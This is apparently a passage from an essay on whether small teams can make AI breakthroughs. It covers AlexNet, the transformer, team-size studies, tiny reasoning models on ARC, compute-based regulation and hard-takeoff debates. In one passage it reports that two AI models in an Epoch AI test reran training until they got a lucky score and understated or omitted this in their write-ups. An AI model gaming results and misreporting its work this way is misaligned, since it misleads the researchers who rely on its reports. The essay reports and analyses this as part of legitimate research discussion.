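| 2020 | GPT-3 | 31 | Mainly OpenAI | Part of a large Microsoft cluster | Design of GPT-2 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | About 280 people credited | OpenAI | Kept secret | Transformer |

Six of the nine papers had ten authors or fewer, so small teams have produced breakthroughs. But an author list doesn't show how much other people had already done.

### Two graphics cards and 50,000 labellers

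Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had five guesses to name the main object in each photograph from a list of 1,000 kinds. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* has 60 million weights. Its first five layers are *convolutional*, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors all over the image. The team trained it in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each. The network was too big for one card's memory, so they split it across both.

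Yann LeCun and colleagues had already trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet added useful refinements, such as randomly switching off neurons during training, but its main advance was to make the old design work at a much larger scale, which Krizhevsky's fast GPU code made possible.

A network with 60 million weights also needs many examples, or it will mostly memorise them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started the ImageNet project in 2007 to collect labelled photographs. Almost 50,000 people in 167 countries sorted and labelled them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. AlexNet was trained on about 1.2 million of these photographs. Three people could build it only because thousands of others had already built the dataset, which was public and free to use.

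### Eight authors and one machine

The transformer came from a large company. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) lists its eight authors in random order and explains in a footnote what each did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed using attention in place of networks that read text in sequence, and began to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the form of attention the design uses, including running several copies in parallel. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tried out many variants, while Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote software that greatly sped up the research.

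One person therefore proposed the central idea, and four people, about half the team, worked mainly on testing and software. Those four may have been just as necessary, since nobody would have adopted the idea without evidence that it worked.

The paper reports training on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, which anyone could rent, rather than on Google's own AI chips. The larger model took 3.5 days, or 672 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $1,000 at cloud prices of about $1.50 per GPU-hour. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, two points more than the best earlier system, which combined several models and used over three times as much computation.

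A university could have afforded that final run. The search for the design cost more, although Vaswani and colleagues give no total and describe the variants only as "countless". A later automated search for better transformer designs would have taken 274,120 hours, or about 31 years, on a machine with eight P100s, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). A big company's advantage at this stage was probably that it could afford many failed experiments.

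The team also built on earlier work on attention. In 2016, Uszkoreit and three colleagues published a small model that compared sentences without using a network that reads words in sequence.

### Where the teams grew

AlexNet and the transformer needed different numbers of people at different stages: the idea, the first demonstration that it works, and the full-scale system that puts it to serious use. Which paper belongs at which stage is partly a matter of judgement, but the numbers are roughly as follows.

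| Line of work | Idea | First demonstration | Full-scale system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 (1970) | 3 (1986) | All the systems below |
| LSTM | 1 (student thesis, 1991) | 2 (1997) | 31 (Google's translation system, 2016) |
| Convolutional networks | 1 (1980) | 7 (digit reader, 1989) | 3 (AlexNet, 2012) |
| Deep Q-learning | 1 (Q-learning, 1989) | 7 (7 games, 2013) | 19 (49 games, 2015) |
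| Neural networks for Go | 2 (2008) | 2 and 4 (separate groups, 2015) | 20 (AlphaGo, 2016) |
| Transformer | 1 (Uszkoreit) | 8 (2017) | 31 (GPT-3, 2020) |
| GPT-style training | 2 (2015) | 4 (GPT-1, 2018) | About 280 (GPT-4, 2023) |

Teams grew mainly at the last stage, building full-scale systems, where they went from three people to hundreds. First demonstrations took two to eight people in every decade, with no clear upward trend. The idea column is weaker evidence, because people usually credit an idea to whoever first wrote it down, and large groups rarely write one down together.

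First demonstrations also needed fairly few resources. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues combined Q-learning, a 1989 method for estimating the future reward of each action, with a convolutional network. Their program outperformed earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. They reused AlexNet's GPU code. In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), other researchers ran the same method on a single GTX 480, an older gaming card, and each experiment took one to three days.

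Go shows what the last stage can add. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compares AlphaGo with the two small groups' programs from 2015. The two-person group's program predicted 44.4% of human experts' moves, and the other, by four people who also worked on AlphaGo, predicted about 55%. When these two programs played whatever move their network suggested, they won only 11 or 12% of their games against good conventional Go programs. AlphaGo's network predicted 57% of expert moves. After further training against itself, it won 85% of its games against one of those conventional programs without looking ahead. With search added, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and then beat the European champion 5–0.

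The full-scale stage added new ideas as well as computing power and engineering. Training took about a month on 50 GPUs. The team also trained a second network to judge who was winning, using 30 million positions from separate games that the program played against itself. Eight of the 20 authors worked on the search and twelve on the networks, and some worked on both.

For language models, more of this stage has been scaling up. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) notes that the GPT series grew from 117 million weights to 175 billion without changing architecture. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes it as ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. Training GPT-3 took about 13,000 times as much computation as training the larger of the original transformers, but its paper had only four times as many authors.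 By 2022, according to *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Google had trained one language model on 4,096 chips and another on 6,144.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer but withholds its size, hardware and training compute. It credits 15 people with optimisation and architecture for the main training run, 36 with data, and 24 with "training run babysitting", though many names appear in more than one group. It also credits people for legal work, security and system administration. Even on a project this large, the group that worked on the core design was not much larger than a small team.

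### Do small teams produce more disruptive work?

Nine famous papers are a very small sample. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans looked for a general pattern in more than 50 million research articles, patents and software projects. The published version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), covers more than 65 million, from 1954 to 2014.

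They measured whether a paper replaced the work it built on. If later researchers cite a paper but ignore its references, it has taken over from them, and Wu and colleagues call it disruptive. If later researchers cite the paper together with its references, it has developed existing work. The measure, called the disruption index, is:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The result runs from −1 to 1.

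In the 2017 version, average disruption fell steadily as teams grew, with a paper's ranking on the index falling by 70% between one author and fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Part of this difference arises because large teams work on different problems. But when Wu and colleagues compared each scientist's small-team papers with their large-team papers, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained.

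Computing was one of the few exceptions. The database of articles covered only journals, and computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. It would have missed the AlexNet and transformer papers, so the result is weak evidence about AI in particular.

Critics then found that a longer reference list lowers a paper's score on the index, even if later researchers treat each reference the same way. This lowers the scores of larger teams, which cite more references. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper that has one reference. Two of them also cite the reference, and five other papers cite only the reference. The score is (8 − 2) / 15, or 0.4. Now suppose the paper has five references, each cited by a different two of the ten papers and by a different five papers outside the ten. All ten now cite one of the references too, and 25 other papers cite only a reference. The score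 falls to (0 − 10) / 35, or about −0.29.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for the number of references and citations and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that their critics had counted only the first five years of citations. They got the same result with a five-year limit, but when they counted ten years or more, small teams were again more disruptive. They argue that small teams' work often takes a decade to get attention.

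The latest study, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, is evidence against small teams. Huang and Xie (2026) analysed 47 million papers, randomly deleting references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as solo authors'. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted two years of citations or thirty, which answers Lin and colleagues' main objection.

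Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which calculates a score for each reference separately and averages them. In the example above, it gives 0.4 in both cases. On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested both indexes on papers that experts had honoured. When they compared a computer science paper that had won a "Test of Time" award with an ordinary paper, the old index ranked the award-winner higher 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The new index did so 94% of the time.

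That test is less convincing than it looks, because the new index also rewards papers for being highly cited. Suppose a paper has only one reference, 1,000 other papers cite that reference, and no paper cites both. The newer paper scores 0.005 (5 / 1,005) if five papers cite it and 0.83 (5,000 / 6,000) if 5,000 do. Award-winning papers tend to have many citations, and so do papers by large teams. Some of the advantage that Huang and Xie found for large teams may therefore come from popularity rather than disruption.

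Most of this dispute is about differences between teams that would all count as small here. The Conversation points out that the 2019 effect already appears as team size goes from one to ten, and Huang and Xie grouped all teams of ten or more together. They found that Nobel Prize-winning papers averaged 6.45 authors, against 2.22 for comparable papers. This is good evidence that important work often takes more than one or two people, but it doesn't suggest that such work takes hundreds.

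### People and failures missing from the record

Author lists leave out many of the people behind a result. AlexNet's list omits the ImageNet labellers and the Nvidia engineers who made it possible to program gaming cards for science. For GPT-4, OpenAI listed people who ran the computers, managed the data and negotiated contracts, and thanked Microsoft for designing and managing the infrastructure. If Krizhevsky's team had given credit as broadly, AlexNet's list would have been longer than GPT-4's. Some of the growth from three people to 280 is therefore a change in who gets credit, though GPT-4 also needed far more hardware than the two gaming cards used to train AlexNet.

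The record also leaves out most failures. The failed projects of the 2000s, such as Numenta and Novamente, are among the few that people remember. James Evans, who worked on the 2019 study, told UChicago News that "most things are going to fail" (*Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*). Suppose 1,000 small teams and ten large ones each look for a breakthrough, and ten small teams and two large ones succeed. A history of the successes would include five times as many small teams as large ones, even though a small team had a 1% chance of success and a large one had a 20% chance. To estimate a small team's chances, we would need to know how many tried, and nobody records that.

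### Several teams with the same idea

A small team that makes a breakthrough may not have been the only one capable of it. Three people made backpropagation famous in 1986, but Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed a similar method in his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at a version of it around 1985.

Several of the later breakthroughs had close rivals too. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory won a traffic-sign recognition contest with convolutional networks trained on GPUs. Two groups published neural networks for Go at almost the same time. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, lists three other designs that also tried to avoid reading text strictly in order, including one from DeepMind and one from Facebook. Within a few months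 of GPT-1 in 2018, other teams published ELMo and BERT, which also learned from large amounts of ordinary text before being applied to particular tasks. ELMo's team trained it in two weeks on three gaming graphics cards.

This happens in other sciences too. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. As with Darwin and Wallace, the usual explanation is that the prerequisites had recently become available. For neural networks, those included fast GPUs and large datasets.

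If a field is ready, some small team may be likely to succeed even though no particular team matters much. Suppose five teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding an idea in a given year. The chance that at least one finds it is 67%, and with only four teams it is still 59%. For the same reason, a team that finds a new principle shouldn't expect to be the only one that has it for long.

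But the teams behind these breakthroughs were not fully independent. Sutskever's name appears on AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-1, GPT-3 and GPT-4, as well as on the 2008 paper about neural networks for Go. Hinton helped write the 1986 backpropagation paper and the AlexNet paper. Nal Kalchbrenner led the work on DeepMind's rival to the transformer and was an author of the AlphaGo paper, and Vaswani and colleagues thanked him for his comments on the transformer paper. These people may have been unusually talented, or may have had unusually good access to computers and to one another. Either way, the record is more encouraging for small teams of well-connected experts than for outsiders.

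## Could a small team make the next breakthrough?

Small teams of experts made several of the breakthroughs behind today's AI using one or two gaming graphics cards, or a single rented machine. Leading language models now take data centres to train, so a team with that little hardware can't compete with them directly. But it could still look for a method that learns from far less data, as people do, and the computing power for that search has become fairly cheap.

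### The price of a lifetime of thinking

In 2025 a commenter replying to Steven Byrnes estimated that a training run of 3 × 10^23 operations, very roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000, and expected that to fall to about $30,000 within five years. In 2005 the world's fastest supercomputer, IBM's BlueGene/L, would have needed 34 years for the same run, so the small projects of that decade could not have completed it even if they had known the right algorithm.

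The estimate depends heavily on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knows. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so 3 × 10^23 operations over that period is about 5 × 10^14 a second. In a 2020 review, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 a second. At the commenter's price, twenty years of learning would cost between $4,000 and $42 million.

Even the top of that range is well below the cost of a leading language model. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. At the same price, that would cost about $330 million, or 1,700 times the $200,000. Companies don't disclose the cost of their 2026 models, but it has probably risen.

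GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and was far from generally intelligent. A lifetime's worth of computing is therefore useful only to a team with a much better learning method, and finding that method would take many attempts. A hundred runs of this size would cost $20 million, as much as investors had put into Carmack's company. A sensible team, however, would test most of its ideas on smaller runs.

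Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch and then run it at human speed. A card that managed 10^14 useful operations a second would need 95 years to perform the 3 × 10^23 operations the commenter assumed, so Byrnes can be right only if the algorithm needs far fewer.

### A reasoning model with seven million weights

Two projects with small models attracted a lot of attention in 2025. Both used ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows two or three coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most puzzles are easy for people. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025, and *ARC-AGI-2 (2025)* lists a top score of 3% for the models its makers had tested by that May.

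Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the first of the two, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), that June. HRM has 27 million weights. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that HRM learned to solve ARC puzzles, hard Sudokus and mazes from about 1,000 examples, without first training on ordinary text. It combines two small networks, a slow one meant to plan and a fast one meant to fill in details. Wang and colleagues based this design on the different speeds at which parts of the brain work.

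Posts about HRM drew more than 4 million views on social media, so the foundation that runs the ARC competition tested it on hidden puzzles. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, down from the 41% that Wang and colleagues had reported on public puzzles, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation's researchers then changed one part at a time to find out where the performance came from:

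- An ordinary transformer of the same size, in place of the two networks, came within about 5 percentage points.
- Letting the model revise its answer once, rather than giving its first attempt, added 13 points. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- Training on only the 400 puzzles in the test, without 560 others, lowered the score from 41% to 31%.

The planner and its assistant, which had made HRM famous, therefore contributed little. Most of the benefit came from repeated revision, a part of the design that Wang and colleagues had hardly described. A researcher at Ndea, Chollet's company, led the analysis. Ndea is pursuing a different approach, but ARC Prize published the code so others could check the results.

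The experiment with 400 puzzles is the most relevant to whether HRM is a general reasoner. HRM had trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it was tested on, though not on the test answers. During the test, it received a label for each puzzle instead of the examples, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data. HRM therefore has to retrain before it can solve a new ARC puzzle, which a person can solve just by looking at it.

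Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung laboratory in Montréal, simplified the method and published the result alone. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced HRM's two networks with one that has two layers and 7 million weights, and called it the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It works like this:

1. The program starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer, and a list of numbers that serves as a scratchpad.
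2. The network updates the scratchpad six times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the scratchpad itself.
3. The same network updates the answer once, using the scratchpad.
4. The program carries out steps 2 and 3 three times in all.
5. In training, it compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights. It then returns to step 2 with its latest answer and scratchpad, up to 16 times.

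TRM runs its two layers seven times in each round, with three rounds in each of 16 revisions. This is equivalent to a network with 672 layers, but the program has to learn the weights of only two. That helps when examples are scarce, because a large network can memorise them. Trained on 1,000 very hard Sudokus and tested on 423,000 more, TRM solved 87.4%, compared with 55% for HRM. A version of TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions solved 79.5%.

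Jolicoeur-Martineau also removed a mathematical shortcut. To save memory, HRM calculated its weight changes from only the last two of six steps, which a theorem justifies if the numbers have stopped changing by then. She found that they were still changing. Using every step in the final round raised the Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%, the largest gain from any single change she tested.

Her comparison with large language models got the most attention.

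| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Training TRM for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four data-centre GPUs. That is 288 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $1,000 at $2 to $3 an hour. The TRM paper won first prize for papers in the 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). One person with a small budget clearly improved on a widely discussed idea and beat some very expensive models on one test.

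However, the figure of 7 million weights excludes the 512 learned numbers that TRM stores for each puzzle's label. TRM also stores a separate set for each of up to 1,000 variants of the puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid turned. For the 960 puzzles used in ARC-AGI-1 training, that could come to about 490 million numbers, seventy times the size of the network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM scores zero without the right label. Voting over 1,000 variants of each puzzle accounted for nearly 11 points of its score, and TRM reached most of its accuracy after the first round of revision.

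The comparison with language models is also uneven. They were given each puzzle for the first time in a prompt, and they could also translate a letter or write a program. TRM has to be trained separately on each kind of puzzle. The Sudoku version that solved 87.4% used no attention, and when Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the same design on mazes, it solved none. TRM is good evidence that one person can still find a useful training method, but it provides little evidence about whether general intelligence is small.

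### How long the lead lasted

Grok 4 was already ahead of TRM when Jolicoeur-Martineau published. Two months later, *Beyond raw intelligence* (TechTalks, 2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45% on ARC-AGI-2 at $77.16 a puzzle, and that Poetiq, a small company, had reached 54% at $30.57. Poetiq wrote a procedure that repeatedly questions existing models and checks their answers. It had not trained a large model of its own, but it benefited from other companies' training runs.

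Small entrants have since done much better. The ARC competition limits hardware, and its best entry in 2025 scored 24% at about $0.20 a puzzle. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). All the winning programs are open source and run offline, so they can't use a company's model over the internet. They can still include a model that a large company trained and gave away.

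By then researchers had moved on to ARC-AGI-3, in which a program plays small interactive games without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000. Tufa Labs won the December competition on the same test with 72.56%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special setup. These scores come from different sets of puzzles and spending limits, so small gaps between them mean little. But they show small teams staying close to the largest companies on a well-defined test, at least where the answers are easy to check.

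### Small companies with large budgets

A handful of companies have a more ambitious goal than building a better puzzle solver. Their founders include several people behind earlier small-team breakthroughs, such as Sutskever (AlexNet), LeCun (convolutional networks) and David Silver, who led AlphaGo.

| Company | Founder | Money | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies | John Carmack | $20 million (2022) | Learning by trial and error, in real time |
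| Ndea | François Chollet, with Mike Knoop | not public | Finding short programs automatically |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, with two others | $3 billion by April 2025 | mostly secret |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | about $1 billion (2026) | Predicting how the physical world will change |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | sought about $1 billion (2026) | Learning from experience instead of human data |

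Some of these companies have few staff but a lot of money. Safe Superintelligence had about 20 employees in 2025 and about $150 million for each of them. At the commenter's price of $200,000, its money would pay for 15,000 lifetime-sized training runs, and Keen's would pay for 100. If the right method needs only that much computing, every company whose budget is public could afford to test it, so they are missing the idea rather than the money.

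Keen has chosen a problem that suits its budget. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises a talk in which Carmack said researchers have become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, where the game pauses until the program chooses its next move. His team built a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera and works the joystick. The console doesn't pause, so the program has to cope with delays and imperfect movements while it learns. DeepMind's program learned to play simulated Atari games in 2013, so if Carmack is right, an important part of the problem was still unsolved twelve years later.

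Sutskever has given a reason for his bet but has not described his method. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that models generalise much worse than people do, and that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. His company had not released a product by then. LeCun also thinks that language models lack something basic. He wants a system to learn from video and other sensor data by predicting a simplified description of what comes next, ignoring unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf. Silver's plan is closest to AlphaZero, but outside games he needs another source of reliable rewards.

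The strongest public models of late 2026 still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That is only weak evidence against the five newcomers, because the oldest dates from 2022, and the idea behind LSTM took six years to go from a student thesis to a full paper. The newcomers also disagree about what is missing. If one of them is right, several of the others are probably working on the wrong problem, though it may still make sense for investors to fund them all.

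### Can AI agents make a small team large?

Corwin argued in 2005 that a lone inventor of AGI would get stuck on the ordinary engineering. AI agents now do much of that work. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians and running on an unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as a possible turning point for mathematics.

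Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, works out what such an effort might cost an outsider. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, which would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million. The money Keen raised in 2022 could have paid for the whole effort once, and Safe Superintelligence could have paid for it 200 times.

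OpenAI's main rival on this problem was a team of two. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems with AI tools for almost a year, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the famous problems. It described its effort as independent (OpenAI, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*) and said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's results. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. After checking its proof, OpenAI offered the pair a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. Buckmaster hurriedly published the pair's own results, along with a complaint about OpenAI's conduct.

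So two people with AI tools kept up with one of the richest laboratories in the world, although one of them worked for another rich laboratory. But the episode also suggests that a small team might not keep its lead for long. A rumour that a solution existed was enough to make a competitor spend millions of dollars' worth of computing on finding one, which it did within five days.

Mathematics also suits agents unusually well, because a program called Lean can check a finished proof line by line. Writing the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean's language and checking it took 17 hours. No similar program can check a new learning method, so somebody has to train models with and without it, compare the results, and make sure the difference isn't luck.

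In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on this kind of work for Epoch AI. Each model had a strong existing training method to improve on, 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that method too recently for either model to have seen it.

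GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models overstated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Newer models that had probably read the human paper did better but still didn't match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult for them too.

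For a small team, the false reports may matter more than the low scores. At $2 to $3 an hour, 3,000 GPU-hours cost less than $10,000, so the team could pay for hundreds of such attempts. But if only one proposal in a thousand is a real advance, and checking each proposal takes a researcher a day, ten people would spend 100 working days checking for every advance they found.

Other evidence supports this. Karpathy let an agent adjust a small training program by itself, and *an apple picking model for ai r and d* quotes him as saying that the improvements were real but not yet ground-breaking research. The successful changes included new settings for the optimiser and even a new random seed, which changes the result only by chance. In the two case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers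 who had posed the questions rejected both results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, is very confident that AI will keep improving at engineering, but he sees little evidence of "big paradigm-shifting insights".

These tests cover few projects, and their results may not last. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in November that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). For now, agents can do engineering work that a small team lacks the staff for, but the team still has to supply the central idea and judge whether it works. Large laboratories can run more agents and use models that nobody else has, so agents help them at least as much as they help small teams.

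### Rules that count operations

A cheap breakthrough would be awkward for governments, which often use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies from 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. At the commenter's price, training runs at these two thresholds would cost about $7 million and $67 million.

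Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins and it has been a fair guide to ability, but it is a fair guide only while methods stay similar. A human-level system that took 3 × 10^23 operations to train would be 33 times below the European threshold and about 330 times below the Californian one. TRM's training took at most about 10^21 operations. A training threshold also misses ability that comes from computing at the time of use, which is how Poetiq got its score.

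One reply is that a discovery would still need large computers to matter. Suppose a human-level system could run at human speed on one data-centre chip, at $2 an hour. A small team with a million dollars could run 57 copies for a year. That would be a remarkable staff, but it would not transform an economy. Running 10,000 copies would cost $175 million a year. The team or a competitor would also want to train a larger version, since the best ideas of the past gained most from scale, and training it would probably cross the threshold. On this view, the method would come under the rules when it became powerful enough to deserve attention.

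This argument is good on economic effects but weaker on safety. Fifty-seven copies of an expert programmer could do serious damage if they tried to break into other people's computers. The rules would also not cover the period between the first small success and the first large training run, when the developers might be learning how dangerous their system was.

Another reply is that ideas spread quickly, so a small team couldn't keep its advantage over companies that the rules do cover. Jolicoeur-Martineau published four months after Wang and colleagues. By November 2026 there were at least seven further variations on this kind of model, including Equilibrium Reasoners and Looped Flows, which *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) discusses. But a cheap method would spread just as quickly to many people who fall below every threshold, and nobody can withdraw code once thousands of people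 have copied it. A secretive company might slow this down, but regulators would then know as little as its rivals.

The laws allow some flexibility. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and California's law tells a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027. Lowering the thresholds to 10^23 would cover a lifetime-sized run, but also many ordinary models no more capable than GPT-3. A rule based on tested abilities would be better targeted, but it could apply only after somebody had built the system and let an outsider test it. The AI Act also exempts models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market, and a small team with a new principle would start with that kind of model.

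## Would a new principle bring a sudden jump in ability?

Rules based on the number of training operations would fail most badly if a new method needed little computation and also produced a very capable system almost immediately. Some researchers expect this. They picture a program that is unimpressive one month and soon afterwards is a *superintelligence*, a system that solves problems far better than people in nearly every field. They call this a *hard takeoff* or, informally, "foom".

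People who think that intelligence is simple often expect a hard takeoff too, but it doesn't follow from simplicity alone.

### From a few principles to a sudden jump

The argument has four steps:

1. Only a few principles of general intelligence are still missing.
2. The last one completes a system that works badly, or not at all, without it.
3. The system's ability then jumps far above what the earlier trend predicted (a *discontinuity*).
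4. Rivals can't catch up quickly, so whoever found the last principle gains a large lead.

Simplicity supports the first step, but the second depends on how the principles fit together. Suppose there are ten, and each one doubles a system's ability, whichever others it already has. Starting from 1, a system with nine of them has an ability of 512, and the tenth raises it to 1,024. But if the system needs all ten to work at all, the tenth raises its ability from 0 to 1,024. Yudkowsky had this all-or-nothing case in mind when he said in 2011 that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly doesn't get you 90% of him.

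The third step requires computing power and knowledge to be easy to get. Even with a complete design, ability would grow slowly if the system took ten years to train, or if people had to teach it one subject at a time.

Simplicity could help or hurt the fourth step. In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. "Lumpy design", in which quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, increases the leader's advantage, and information leaks reduce it. A single decisive idea would make the design lumpy, but it would also be easy to leak, since one departing employee might explain it in an afternoon.

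### What separates people from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for a threshold comes from evolution. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he points out that human and chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas, though some are larger in humans. The two lineages separated about five million years ago, which he considers too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Yet chimpanzees, though better than people at skills such as fishing ants out of a nest, do no science and play almost no part in the economy. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in a mind's design can have an enormous effect, and he expects one AI project to cross such a threshold before the others.

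Hanson explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees by culture, meaning the ability to pass on insights and build on them. Language made human culture more precise, and free hands and wide ranges made it more useful. He thought culture also had a threshold, bringing little benefit until there was enough to support it. Humans could therefore become far more capable than chimpanzees without a great difference in brain design. He added that temperament keeps chimpanzees out of most jobs, since few animal species are willing to take orders.

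When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson answered that many jobs in a laboratory don't take much intelligence. That is a weak reply, because the argument is about making discoveries. But culture is a good reason to doubt that a better brain brings *sudden* power. Hanson noted that whatever first set humans apart made their population grow faster, but did not immediately let them support a larger one. The change was quick by the standards of evolution, but it took many thousands of years to lead to farming, let alone science.

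Yudkowsky answered that computers are much faster than brains. A laptop's processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, and a neuron at about 200. If a machine could do what a brain does a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, objects that comparing these speeds is wrong because a brain is powerful through billions of parts working at once. Neural networks also need chips that work in parallel, and a machine that does one step after another very quickly leaves most of its circuits idle.

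The AI researcher Richard Ngo at first found the chimpanzee argument fairly convincing but changed his mind after studying the details. In a written conversation with Yudkowsky (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he argues that culture made such a sharp difference because early humans had no other intelligent species to learn from. If they had, they would have acquired culture more gradually. AI systems are different because people can fill in whatever the systems can't yet do. A program that writes good code but plans badly is already useful to a programmer who plans well, so its value rises gradually as it improves.

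Yudkowsky replied that the lesson of human history is more general. It included one strange threshold, he argued, so we should expect others in the development of AI, even if nobody can say where. That is a fair reason not to rule out a jump, but it doesn't show how likely one is or that a new principle would cause it.

### One project or the whole economy?

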